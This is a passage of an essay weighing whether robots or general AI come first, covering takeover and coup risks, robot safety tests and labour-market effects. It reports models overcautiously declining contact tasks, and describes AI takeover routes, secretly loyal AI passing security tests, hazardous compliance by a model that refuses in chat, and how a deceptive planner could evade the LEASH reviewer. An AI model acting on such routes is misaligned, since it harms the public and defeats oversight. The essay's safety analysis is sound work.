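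Speed would also make it harder for governments to correct mistakes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates this by imagining the past century's developments happening in ten years. At that pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Similarly, if the number of robots doubled every year, a parliament that spent two years on a robot safety law would have four times as many robots to regulate by the end.

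This order would at least give visible warning of the build-up, because mines, factories and power lines are hard to hide and take time to build. They would show that a takeover was becoming possible, but not whether any AI intended one, since they would look much the same whether or not the AI planning them was loyal. Cotra suggests looking for more specific signs. A current model that tried to take over would try to become less dependent on people, and its developers could watch for that.

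### If robots come first

If robots were deployed first, they would already be in place when a more capable AI arrived. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, that a single software update or hack could put millions of robots under the control of a hostile foreign state, a terrorist group or a misaligned AGI.

The main example is a hypothetical attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Robots, drones and driverless vehicles carry explosives to the area's oil and gas tanks, while other vehicles block the roads and driverless locomotives block the railway. About a million people live or work nearby, and the ports handle a third of the country's container shipping. Repairs could be slow because robots might have replaced the workers who once did them.

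Vermeer and colleagues also argue that robots will vastly outnumber the officials responsible for protecting the public. But they compare a worldwide total, including drones and driverless vehicles, with the federal workforce of the United States. This comparison is a poor measure of the danger, since many of those machines are in other countries or can't do much harm. Shared software is a better reason for concern, because the same problem can disrupt many machines at once, as happened to Waymo's cars during San Francisco's power cut.

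The danger depends heavily on what the robots can do. Vermeer and colleagues point out that a hacked robot vacuum cleaner can do far less harm than a hacked humanoid, and that an AGI would have less use for a robot whose onboard computer couldn't run a large model. Most robots deployed so far can do only a narrow range of tasks. An AI that seized every welding arm and towel-folding machine in the world still couldn't keep itself running. It would be more dangerous if companies sold millions of versatile humanoids with limited intelligence and updated them over the internet. An AI could use those humanoids to do terrible damage, but it wouldn't be self-sufficient at first because people would still have to repair them.

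Where robots work matters as much for takeover risk as how many there are. Robots in mines, power stations and chip factories could greatly reduce the number of people needed to keep AI running, before anyone had built an AI capable of exploiting the change. Robots in nursing homes would hardly affect that number.

The main advantage of having robots first is that years of accidents, hacks and lawsuits would teach engineers to build better emergency stops and give regulators time to learn their job. Vermeer and colleagues cite the American aviation authorities as an imperfect precedent. Air travel became safer partly because investigators could learn from each crash while other planes kept flying. Robot accidents could teach engineers about grip strength or passwords. They would teach much less about an AI that hides its aims, because a robot that folds towels wouldn't do this. People who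 had lived safely with a robot for ten years might also see little risk in an update that made it far more intelligent.

Vermeer and colleagues want governments to act before robots spread, while designs and standards are still easy to change. If robots came first, people would see a large fleet coming years in advance, but they might have only hours of warning that it had become dangerous, because a company can install new software overnight.

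If general intelligence came first, people would have less experience with robots, but they would still control the electricity supply when they first faced an AI that could plan a takeover. This seems the better order for correcting the most serious mistake, a misaligned AGI, if building the robots takes years. Most of the advantage would disappear if building them took months or if the AI found a biological alternative to robots. Narrow robots don't change this comparison much, because they give people experience without giving a hostile AI much to seize.

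### Who would command the robots

Robots could also help a person seize power, which would require them to be obedient rather than misaligned. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) points out that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. During a constitutional crisis in South Korea in 2024, some military commanders refused orders, which probably prevented something worse, according to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*. Robots loyal only to the president would not have refused. If workers had then gone on strike in protest, other robots could have done their jobs.

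Someone plotting a coup might not need a whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening. A plotter with exclusive access to an AI skilled at hacking could seize robots the military already uses. *AI-Enabled Coups* also describes a slower method, in which the head of an AI company tells its AI systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation builds the same loyalty into the next, and eventually into military robots, which pass their security tests and later carry out the coup.

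Tom Davidson, who co-wrote that report, told 80,000 Hours that the Industrial Revolution helped democracy emerge because countries gained an advantage from having educated, free populations. AI could reverse this. If robots did the work and the fighting, a government would have less practical need for healthy or contented citizens. Countries that depend on oil revenue are a rough comparison, since their governments can also raise money without much help from the population. Many are autocracies, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that institutions established beforehand can survive even if citizens lose economic bargaining power.

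*AI-Enabled Coups* is about AI that outperforms top experts and can control robots well enough to replace soldiers. The two abilities could arrive at different times. If intelligence came first, a ruler could automate surveillance and propaganda early but would still need human soldiers, who could refuse to fire. If robots came first, armies might replace many soldiers with armed machines before AGI existed, and a machine doesn't need general intelligence to fire on a crowd. Such machines would still need operators and technicians, but a plotter would have far fewer people to win over. A robots-first order could therefore also bring forward the danger of a coup.

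### Losing the race to AGI and winning the industrial one

The same concern arises between countries. In Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states could reach AGI after their rivals but still become industrially dominant, because they might have a structural advantage in an industrial explosion.

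A rival might steal AGI software or develop its own within a year or two, but robot factories need land, power lines and huge investment. A government that can ignore residents' objections could build the factories faster, and it could hold down consumption to put more of the country's output into new ones. If robot production doubled every year in both countries, the one that started two years earlier would have four times the other's output.

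China leads in both industrial robots and humanoids without clearly leading in AI. This doesn't show that authoritarian rule is the reason, since Japan and South Korea are democracies whose factories also use robots heavily. A country with AGI could also use it to direct human workers and design factories, which might help it catch up in robots.

The podcast also discusses whether having twice a rival's GDP could amount to a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance. An economy growing by 2.3% a year doubles in about 30 years. But a larger economy isn't necessarily more advanced. China's is more than four times the size of Japan's, which by this rule would put China about 60 years ahead. The comparison would be more convincing if the larger economy had grown by inventing better machines rather than only building more of the same ones. Quantity can still matter in a war, and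 Binder discusses physical output as a source of hard power in his interview with Moorhouse.

A country might not have to outgrow its rivals if it supplied their robots. Vermeer and colleagues warn that if Chinese firms became major suppliers of robots to the United States, China could gain new ways to spy and carry out sabotage there. That danger could arise well before AGI, because a government would only have to make a manufacturer change the software on robots its customers had already installed.

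## How the order affects safety work, and whether it can be chosen

The order also affects how people learn to make AI safe, because engineers and regulators learn a great deal from systems already in use. Many of those lessons will come from physical accidents, such as dropped plates and burned hands, if robots come first, and from software if general intelligence does. In the second case, robots will arrive later but over a shorter period.

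### Gradual deployment and the direct route

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) sets out the best-known case for learning through use. The company wanted to release increasingly powerful systems and gain experience with each one, because what seems right in theory often goes wrong in practice. It hoped this would minimise situations in which the world has only "one shot to get it right".

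A weak system usually does limited harm when it fails. In 2023 a New York judge imposed a $5,000 fine on two lawyers who had filed a brief containing cases that ChatGPT had invented, and courts elsewhere began to write rules about AI. With enough episodes like this, engineers and institutions get practice handling failures before one could be catastrophic.

The argument works only if weak systems fail in ways that resemble the failures of strong ones, and if people have time to respond between one version and the next. That time may be shrinking. Fortune (2026) reports that in mid-August OpenAI ran more experiments per researcher than at any time since it began counting in January 2025, though people still decided which systems to deploy. OpenAI also earns money from early releases, and The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* notes that learning from today's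 systems fits the company's commercial strategy. This is a reason to examine the argument closely, but it doesn't refute it.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. The company planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, so that competitors couldn't push it into bad compromises. In November 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutskever whether the plan was still to go straight to superintelligence, and he answered "Maybe". He said that superintelligence might take too long to reach, and that the world benefits from seeing powerful AI at work. He thinks even most AI researchers can't imagine future systems from a description. He now placed more importance on deploying AI incrementally and in advance, and said this might change his company's plans.

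Patel added that he couldn't think of another engineering field in which people had made a product safe mostly by thinking about it. Aircraft and the Linux operating system became more reliable because engineers found failures in use and fixed them.

The two routes are more alike than they sound, because Sutskever would release even a superintelligence gradually and imagines it as a brilliant student who still has to learn each job. They still differ on how capable the first public system should be. Patel's examples favour starting with a less capable one, since an airline can survive one crash but the world might not survive one failure of a superintelligence.

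None of this supports building robots first. OpenAI's argument supports releasing weak versions of whatever will later be dangerous, and a towel-folding robot isn't a weak version of AGI. Companies can release general models step by step in either order. Robots add to the safety benefits of gradual release only if they reveal failures that software doesn't.

### A failure that only a robot revealed

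Robot experiments have revealed at least one safety problem. In *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, Grover (2026) had GPT-6 Astra control a cheap robot arm and gave it plainly hazardous household instructions, such as putting a knife in a toy basket. The model never refused. It attempted the harmful act in all 15 trials and completed it in four. The model could also give up, an option meant for impossible goals, but it never cited the danger when it did so.

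Before the model made its first movement, Grover then had it say whether it would carry out the instruction, given the camera images. This check would have stopped all 15 hazardous trials and none of 15 harmless ones. The model could recognise the danger, but the control software prompted it only for the next movement, so a safety test done by chat alone would have missed the problem.

The experiment included only three hazardous tasks, but a student found the failure using a low-cost robot arm, without deploying it to customers. Testing models on laboratory robots can therefore provide some of the benefits expected from early deployment without putting households at risk.

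### Running a bath safely

*What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026), a Google DeepMind article, opens with a request to a robot: "Run me a bath—nice and toasty." It then describes an imagined 2036 in which humanoids fetch and carry in crowded care homes so that staff have time for the residents. A robot could get the bath wrong in several ways, and engineers use different methods to prevent them.

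A force limit caps how hard the robot can push, so it can't crush the fingers of a resident who reaches for the tap at the same time. Collision avoidance keeps it from swinging an arm into her. According to *Open questions in physical AI safety*, an online essay, existing methods handle this kind of safety well, mostly regardless of which model controls the robot.

Neither safeguard would detect that the water is too hot. A robot can fill a tub with scalding water without touching anyone. It has to judge how hot a "toasty" bath should be for an old woman with thin skin, check that nobody is already in the tub, and remember to turn off the tap. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* calls this semantic safety, and compares the semantic, physical and operational layers of safety to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, but the next may stop a hazard that gets through.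 An operational safeguard here might be a rule that only staff can order a bath.

Engineers can sometimes prevent harm without relying on the AI's judgement. A valve that caps the water temperature prevents scalds even if the robot misunderstands the request. In Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue*, a researcher argues for safeguards that work when the AI is wrong, such as zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter and a physical emergency brake. That seems right wherever such a safeguard exists, but engineers can't build one for every hazard. In GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, the researcher Alexander Robey says that shutting down at preset limits was often enough when engineers could foresee most of the risks, but that robots run by AI meet too many kinds of input for that to be enough.

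Some safeguards use AI to trigger a physical stop. Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2 halted a humanoid when a person came near and resumed work only when the area was clear. Google DeepMind had described a similar feature of an earlier model as ongoing research and not a guaranteed safety-rated system, so a careful factory would still keep fences between its robots and workers.

### What the safety tests have found

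Google DeepMind tests robots' judgement with a series of benchmarks called ASIMOV. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) presents the second version, which is based on injury reports from American hospitals because waiting for robots to cause accidents would yield little data and lead to deaths. In one scenario, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model has to identify the likely injury, its severity, and whether a proposed action would help.

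Three leading models of the time identified the type of injury from text in 92.3% of cases on average, but the best score for judging the effect of an action was 74%. When shown videos, Gemini 2.5 Pro placed the last moment to intervene within half a second of the correct time in 56% of cases. Models did worst at respecting a robot's physical limits. They had to point to objects in a picture that the robot could handle safely under a stated limit, such as lifting no more than 20 kg, and they broke the limit in 38.6% to 75% of cases.

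Newer robotics models do better at safety tasks. *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (Graesser and Xu, 2026) reported that the model was better than the general model Gemini 3.0 Flash at perceiving injury risks, by 6% in text and 10% in video. Hansen and Xu then reported that ER 2 beat ER 1.6 and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby.

In July 2026 Google added ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests a model that supervises a robot's controller. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals* page, the model has to refuse tasks that break the robot's limits, stop the robot when hardware fails or a person comes too close, keep the controller away from tasks it probably can't do, and ask for help when an instruction is unclear. These skills are more useful than naming injuries. But *ARC* (2026), a proposal for certifying robots, points out that a good score doesn't make a particular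 robot safe in a particular building. According to the survey *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), the field still lacks tests of whether a whole system intervenes in time on a real robot.

The best recent figures come from *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which had models move a robot arm in 92 simulated tasks and 13 real ones. Some instructions were dangerous in themselves, like putting a phone in water. In other tasks, the danger came from the route the robot took or appeared partway through, as when a cat jumped into a laundry basket just before the robot was due to drop a dumbbell into it. Others tested whether the robot obeyed a planted note or forgot an allergy the user had mentioned earlier. A run counted as harmful even if the harm was only potential, as when the robot carried a knife over someone's hand.

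Zhu and colleagues then added a safety layer, also called LEASH. A separate, faster model reviews the instruction, each proposed action, and each attempt to release the gripper or pour a liquid, and can block any of them. The planner and the reviewer use the same written safety rules. The table shows the share of runs that were harmful.

| Model | Simulation, alone | Simulation, with LEASH | Real arm, alone | Real arm, with LEASH |
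|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11% | 0% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9% | 6% | 15% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18% | 1% | 38% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not tested | Not tested | 23% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61% | 13% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Grok 4.7 | Not tested | Not tested | 77% | 38% |

Each zero for the real arm comes from 13 runs, too few to rule out a true rate as high as one in five. The evidence for improvement is much stronger in simulation, where each model had 276 runs. Achieving the improvement added less than 2% to task time for the two models that Zhu and colleagues measured.

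With LEASH, four models completed 11 of the 13 real tasks safely. All four failed the other two, which were moving a cleaver around a person's hand and handing someone a small knife. In several of these trials, the robot lifted its arm and then declined the task, or moved the knife well away and never handed it over. In simulation, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol had rarely declined such tasks. A robot that won't act near people is safe in a sense, but it is of little use for tasks that require contact, such as helping someone into a bath.

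### Standards and the law

The rules for factory arms are well ahead of the rules for humanoids. In February 2025, ISO, the international standards body, published a revision of ISO 10218, its main standard for industrial robots. According to the newsletter *The Qualification Doesn’t Transfer*, this was the first major overhaul in fourteen years, and it dropped the term "collaborative robot". Whether a robot can safely work beside people now depends on the application as well as the machine. This makes sense, because an arm that is harmless with a sponge may be dangerous with a knife. But the approach is awkward for general-purpose robots, because somebody has to assess each application and the owner of a household humanoid might give it a new one every hour.

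Cutting the power, which usually makes a factory arm safe, makes a humanoid fall over. In 2025 ISO was drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that must actively keep their balance, but it covers only industrial robots, so it wouldn't settle what is safe in a private home.

The European Union's new Machinery Regulation, due to apply from 20 January 2027, requires an outside body to assess machine-learning systems with "self-evolving behaviour" when they perform a safety function. A vision system that decides when to stop for a person could fall under this rule, although it is debatable whether a model that stops learning before sale is self-evolving. A planner that picks the bath temperature might fall outside it if the manufacturer relies on a valve for safety. This gives manufacturers a reason to keep safety functions out of the AI, much as the Oxford researcher recommends.

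Courts have not yet tested how product liability and consumer protection laws apply to such robots. The Oxford researcher expects companies to favour speed over caution until regulators say who is liable.

Deploying robots before AGI is developed would help standards committees and courts, because they work slowly and need actual products and injuries to consider. An AGI could draft a standard in an afternoon, but manufacturers, insurers and unions would still have to agree to it.

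### Whether lessons from accidents apply to deception

People can learn a lot about carelessness from robot accidents, but it's less clear that they can learn anything from them about a capable model that deceives its developers or seeks power.

Some of the institutions would carry over to AGI. A regulator that has learned to demand recordings after an accident, send in independent investigators and order a recall would be better prepared for a misbehaving AGI than one starting from nothing. Grover's result also applies, since it shows that a model's answers in conversation are poor evidence of what it will do when given a job. This matters at least as much for an AI that manages a company's money as for one that handles a knife.

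The remedies carry over less well. Grover's check works because the model answers honestly when asked, and a model trying to do harm could lie. LEASH is sturdier because it doesn't depend on the planner's honesty. But during a long movement it reviews only the opening of the gripper and pouring, so a planner trying to evade it could do damage in some other way. Zhu and colleagues tested careless or incompetent planners, with no reason to think that any were trying to get past the reviewer, so the reviewer's success is little evidence that it would stop a planner that was.

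A good record is also weaker evidence of future behavior for a model that hides its aims than for a robot. If a robot carries 10,000 plates and breaks ten, its owner knows roughly how many it will break next year. But the model may behave well only for as long as it needs people, so its record doesn't show how it will behave after that.

Researchers therefore have to look for deception deliberately, for example by giving a model a chance to cheat when nobody appears to be watching. They can do this with software today. Robots would add some realistic situations, but waiting for them to spread before studying deception would waste years.

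### Which dangerous technology should come first

In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a principle for questions like this, called differential technological development, which he developed further in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The principle is to slow dangerous technologies, especially those that threaten humanity's survival, and speed up those that reduce such dangers. Changing which of two technologies arrives first may be enough, without stopping either forever.

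Bostrom's main example was superintelligence and advanced nanotechnology. He thought superintelligence should probably come first, because a well-designed one could protect people from nanotechnology, but nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safe. Suppose nanotechnology carries a 10% chance of catastrophe and superintelligence 20%. If nanotechnology comes first and people have to survive both unaided, the total risk is 28% (1 − 0.9 × 0.8). If superintelligence comes first and, when it goes well, cuts the nanotechnology risk to 1%, the total is about 21% (1 − 0.8 × 0.99).

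Bostrom's case for developing AGI before nanotechnology depends on AGI almost eliminating a large separate risk. Robots of limited intelligence kill people in accidents but hardly threaten humanity by themselves, so AGI has little such risk to remove, and the example doesn't show that AGI should come before robots. The better order depends on whether having robots already in place would raise or lower the 20%. They would raise it if they could keep an AI's power stations and chip factories running without people, and lower it if years of using them had produced competent regulators.

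The answer is therefore different for a robot that carries laundry than for a fleet of robots that can run a silicon mine without human help. The principle is more useful when applied to each kind of robot than to robotics as a whole.

### Slowing robots, slowing general AI, or neither

Slowing all robotics would prolong AI's dependence on human workers, but it would also leave understaffed care homes without lifting aids and keep people in dangerous jobs such as mining. It might also fail when it mattered most, because an AGI could spend the delay perfecting robot designs. Once the limits were lifted or broken, factories would then build better robots faster than they otherwise could have. A narrower policy would limit full automation only in the industries that keep AI running, and keep trained people in posts there. This would do far less harm while preserving most of AI's dependence on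 people.

Slowing general AI would give researchers more time to find out whether their models are misaligned. Robots would keep spreading in the meantime, making the deployment-first order more likely, and that order looked slightly worse for correcting a misaligned AGI. The delay still seems worthwhile while most robots are narrow, because extra warehouse arms would add little to what an AI could do alone, and two more years of alignment research could help a great deal. It would be less worthwhile if it lasted until versatile humanoids were running the supply chain.

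A government could also speed up safety work without changing the pace of general AI or robotics, which is another form of differential development. Reviewers like LEASH, independent brakes and better tests would help in either order, and the case for them doesn't depend on timelines. A government could also require manufacturers to send a major software update to a small part of a fleet first and wait before updating the rest, which would give weeks of warning instead of hours. But safety work on robots won't align an AGI, so it can't replace time for work on general models.

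### Whether anyone could change the order

Bostrom warned in *Superintelligence* that technologies can be coupled, so that developing one leads to another. Robotics and general AI are tightly coupled, because engineers build many robot models from general ones and train them with similar methods. A government that funded robots to get them before AGI would also pay for computing power and research that speed up AGI. Slowing the development of general models would slow robotics too, though perhaps less, since Figure has trained a household robot without a general model.

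Investors are funding both general intelligence and robots. *The case for physical AI safety*, an online essay, reports that start-ups building general robot models have raised at least $7.9 billion, and makers of general-purpose humanoids another $10.8 billion. If one country restrained its firms, much of that money could move to other countries.

It would probably go to China, whose companies already ship nearly all the world's humanoids. The Chinese industry ministry published a plan for humanoid robots in 2023, and the premier's annual report to the legislature named embodied AI as an industry of the future in 2025. But that November, the government's main planning agency warned that more than 150 companies were making humanoids, many of them very similar. The agency was worried about waste and a bubble, not AI takeover. The warning suggests that Beijing is willing to restrain the industry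 for its own reasons, but not that it would do so to preserve a particular order.

*Understanding and tracking developments in robotics* raises the possibility of chokepoints, meaning components that only one country or company can make. Precision gearboxes are in short supply, but Chinese firms make them too, so export controls on them would do little to slow China. Advanced AI chips are a much better chokepoint, because very few factories can make them. General AI is therefore easier to slow from outside than robotics, at least while it depends on those chips.

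The 2026 proposals to pace AI target general models. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* supports an organisation that would let the world slow frontier development when needed. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the American government in July to back tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In November, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one, though he opposes a general pause. OpenAI still aims to have AI doing a significant share of its research by March 2028.

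Waits of 90 days would hardly change the intelligence-first order. If robot output doubles every year, it grows by only about a fifth in that time. Over five such waits in a row, about 15 months, it would slightly more than double, but robots do very little of the world's physical work to begin with. The waits could still be valuable because they would give people more time, and 90 days is long enough to test a model for deception.

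A lasting change would need the United States and China to agree on limits and to check that both were keeping them. Inspectors could find computing clusters, which use a lot of power and are hard to hide. Agreeing on which robots are too capable would be harder, since the same humanoid can stock shelves or, with different software, run a chip factory. Governments have much more control over where robots work on their own territory. A government could, without anyone else's consent, allow robots in warehouses and care homes early and keep people in charge of its power stations.

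## How the order affects jobs and wages

Reserving power station jobs for people would protect few workers, because most do nothing that a government would restrict for safety. Their prospects depend on whether general intelligence or robots arrive first, and how long the other takes to follow. If general intelligence comes first, accountants and programmers will face competition from machines, but roofers won't. If robots come first, warehouse workers and drivers will be looking for other work.

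The order also affects the pay of people who keep their jobs. Most goods and services take both thinking and physical work, so when machines make one of these abundant, the other becomes scarce and pays more.

### A model with two kinds of work

Suppose an economy produces output Y from cognitive work C and physical work P:

Y = 1 / (0.5/C + 0.5/P)

Doubling both cognitive and physical work doubles output, but neither can easily replace the other. For example, architects can't make up for a shortage of bricklayers by drawing more plans. With one unit of physical work, output can never exceed 2, however much cognitive work is available.

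In a competitive market, a unit of work earns what one more unit would add to output. That amount is 0.5 × (Y/P)² for physical work and 0.5 × (Y/C)² for cognitive work. In the table, people always supply one unit of each kind of work and machines supply the rest.

| Situation | C | P | Output | Pay per unit of cognitive work | Pay per unit of physical work | Workers' share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
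| No machines | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 100% |
| AI first | 10 | 1 | 1.82 | 0.017 | 1.65 | 92% |
| Robots first | 1 | 10 | 1.82 | 1.65 | 0.017 | 92% |
| Both | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10% |

If AI comes first, physical workers earn more than three times as much as before, and cognitive workers earn about a thirtieth of what they did. The owners of the AI get only 8% of output, because AI has made cognitive work cheap. Once robots arrive too, both wages return to their starting level of 0.5. Workers can then buy as much as before, but output has grown tenfold and their share of it has fallen to a tenth. If robots come first, the effects on the two groups are reversed at first, and the economy ends up in the same position.

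### When office workers move into manual jobs

In the table, office workers stay in jobs that pay almost nothing, but in practice many would look for manual work. If they all moved and were as productive as existing manual workers, physical work would rise to two units, machines would supply nine units of cognitive work, and manual pay would be 1.34. Existing manual workers would lose about a fifth of their pay, but everyone would earn well over the original 0.5. Even if the newcomers were half as productive, they would earn about 0.73.

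This is too optimistic, partly because the model leaves out tools and the years it can take to learn a trade. Kording and Marinescu (2025) include buildings and equipment in their model in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*. If many more people share the same vans and workshops, each worker adds less to output. In their main simulation, wages first rise as AI makes the economy more productive, then fall as workers crowd into physical jobs. But if the stock of AI doubles every six months, wages rise throughout the period of automation and then level off.

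Both models assume that cognitive and physical work are poor substitutes for each other. Kording and Marinescu have no direct measurement of this, so they borrow an estimate of how easily manufacturers swap labour for capital. If customers are willing to replace a gym class with an AI trainer on a screen, or a shop assistant with a website, physical workers will gain less from cheap intelligence than the table suggests.

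### What industrial robots did to employment

Industrial robots are an early example of machines taking over physical work before AGI. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo compared local labour markets in the US between 1990 and 2007. They estimated that one more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of the population in work by about 0.2 percentage points and wages by about 0.42%. If 60% of adults have jobs, the fall in employment is roughly three jobs per robot.

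Anthropic notes in a study of AI and employment that research on industrial robots has reached opposing conclusions. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels found in *Robots at Work* (2018), a study of 17 countries, that robots raised productivity without clearly reducing total employment, though less-skilled workers did a smaller share of the work. This could be consistent with the job losses found in the United States, because a town with a car plant can lose jobs while cheaper cars leave people elsewhere with more to spend. Effects can also vary by workplace, and Japanese nursing homes with robots employed no fewer staff. The American losses were small nationally, because industry added only about one robot per thousand workers over roughly that period. A much larger number of more versatile robots could have quite different effects.

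### Young workers in jobs exposed to AI

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence about AI. It uses American payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month and ranks occupations by exposure, meaning how much of the work language models could speed up. Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the others. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

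Employers mostly opened this gap by hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do whole tasks rather than to help with them. Total employment in the sample still grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, so there is no sign of mass displacement.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap, and they report several reasons to doubt that it did. When they compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, one of their main estimates falls from 18 percentage points to 9. Exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic, and about 13 points of their 30-point relative decline since mid-2020 only reversed that boom. Between 2022 and 2024, the payroll records showed a gap of 13 points, but a national survey found a gap of about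 2 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

Iscenko and Millet (2026) consider the case for blaming AI for the fall in entry-level hiring flawed. One rival explanation is that interest rates rose sharply in 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. Brynjolfsson and colleagues replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that higher rates are a poor explanation for why entry-level hiring fell so disproportionately. Their August data support this, since the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to be the least exposed to AI, and adjusting for that sensitivity barely changes the estimate. Other researchers attribute much of the pattern to remote work, which may make firms less willing to train beginners.

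The interest-rate explanation has become less convincing as the gap has kept widening. AI has probably reduced entry-level hiring in some office jobs, but the education adjustment and the national survey suggest that the 19% figure is too high for the whole economy. Anthropic's study, which uses a different national survey, found no significant rise in unemployment in exposed occupations. It found a 14% fall in the rate at which young people started jobs in those occupations, but the fall was barely statistically significant.

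National figures for November 2026 don't clearly show whether general intelligence or robots are coming first. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. Unemployment fell to 4.0% only because people left the labour force. Manufacturing added 13,000 jobs, helped by investment in AI, and construction added 8,000, but transport and warehousing lost 13,000. If AI had already made manual workers scarce, their pay should be rising faster than other pay. But the payroll records show little difference in pay trends between jobs more and less exposed to AI, and average national hourly wages rose by 3% while prices rose by 3.7%.

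### Working on instructions from AI

If AGI arrives before capable robots, many people may spend the years in between working under the direction of AI. A former bookkeeper could do useful manual work without a long apprenticeship by following instructions through an earpiece.

The effect on pay depends on which part of the job the AI takes over. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson, who describe jobs as bundles of tasks. If technology does the tasks that need little expertise, fewer people may do the job but earn more. If it does the expert tasks, pay may fall. Much of an electrician's expertise is in finding faults and knowing what is safe to touch. An AI that could provide this expertise through an earpiece would let many more people compete for the work.

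The two-input model illustrates who would gain. Suppose the office workers have already moved and everyone now does two units of physical work instead of one, in line with Forethought's estimate of what AI direction could achieve. Most of that gain would come from bringing ordinary workers up to the standard of the best. Pay per unit falls from 1.34 to 0.96, but an ordinary worker's total pay rises from 1.34 to 1.92. An exceptional electrician who already did two units without help also earns 1.92, down from 2.68.

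These figures depend on employers competing for workers and passing the gains on to them. But a worker who only follows instructions is easy to replace, and the company that owns the AI could charge heavily for its advice. Forethought's estimate is for output rather than pay.

Workers could lose skill and autonomy even if their pay rose. A trainee who spent five years following an AI's instructions through an earpiece might never learn to find a fault alone, which would be dangerous if the connection failed or the AI was wrong. A good system could explain its instructions and teach the trade, but employers have little reason to pay for teaching if the instructions alone are enough. Employers can also use the camera that guides a worker's hands to record how long she rests.

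The recordings could also end these jobs sooner. Figure already trains humanoids on recordings of people, and millions of directed workers would produce a huge supply, with the instruction for each step. Unions would have good reason to bargain over who owns the recordings as well as hourly pay.

### Wages once machines can do everything

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) analyses where wages end up. His definition of AGI includes physical work done by computer-controlled machines, so it corresponds to the last row of the table, where both kinds of machine have arrived.

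Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy, which an economy must expand to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as hospitality or crafts, which it can grow without. In his model, machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too. Some supplementary work may stay entirely with people because the computing power needed to do it is worth more elsewhere.

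Wages stay above zero because employing a worker saves some computing power, which is costly. But nobody will pay a person more than it costs a machine to do the same work. If a machine can do an hour of plumbing for $40, plumbers can't charge much more than that. This limit doesn't rise as the economy grows, so labour's share of output shrinks towards zero.

Restrepo also argues that total wages would be no lower than before AGI. A group of workers could set up a zone without AGI and produce what they produced before. If that output were worth more than what they earned outside the zone, a competitive economy would already have arranged for them to produce it. Because the argument is about total wages, some workers could still lose a great deal. Restrepo acknowledges that the argument assumes computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. If workers in the zone needed land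 or machinery, they would have to outbid the AGI economy for it.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) includes such capital and reaches a bleaker result. If machines take over all work within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete. If it takes five years, the collapse comes after about three. In the scenario closest to an economy with AGI and few robots, machines quickly take over a large share of tasks, but people keep a long tail of them. Wages still collapse, but they start to recover around the ninth year, once investment has made labour scarce again.

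*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) adds the difficulty of physical work to Restrepo's model. If machines can never do some essential physical task, labour keeps a fixed share of output. In Bara's numerical example, machines take over cognitive work after about 11 years and physical work after about 92, and labour receives half of all income in between. The dates are poor forecasts because Bara assumes that a lack of computing power holds robots back, but robot developers have used only a small part of the computing power available to them.

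### Which order leaves more time to prepare

Restrepo describes two kinds of transition. When computing power is scarce, automation is gradual and wages change smoothly. When the obstacle is know-how, a breakthrough can let machines take over a task at once. Workers whose tasks machines can't yet do may earn a large wage premium and then suddenly lose it.

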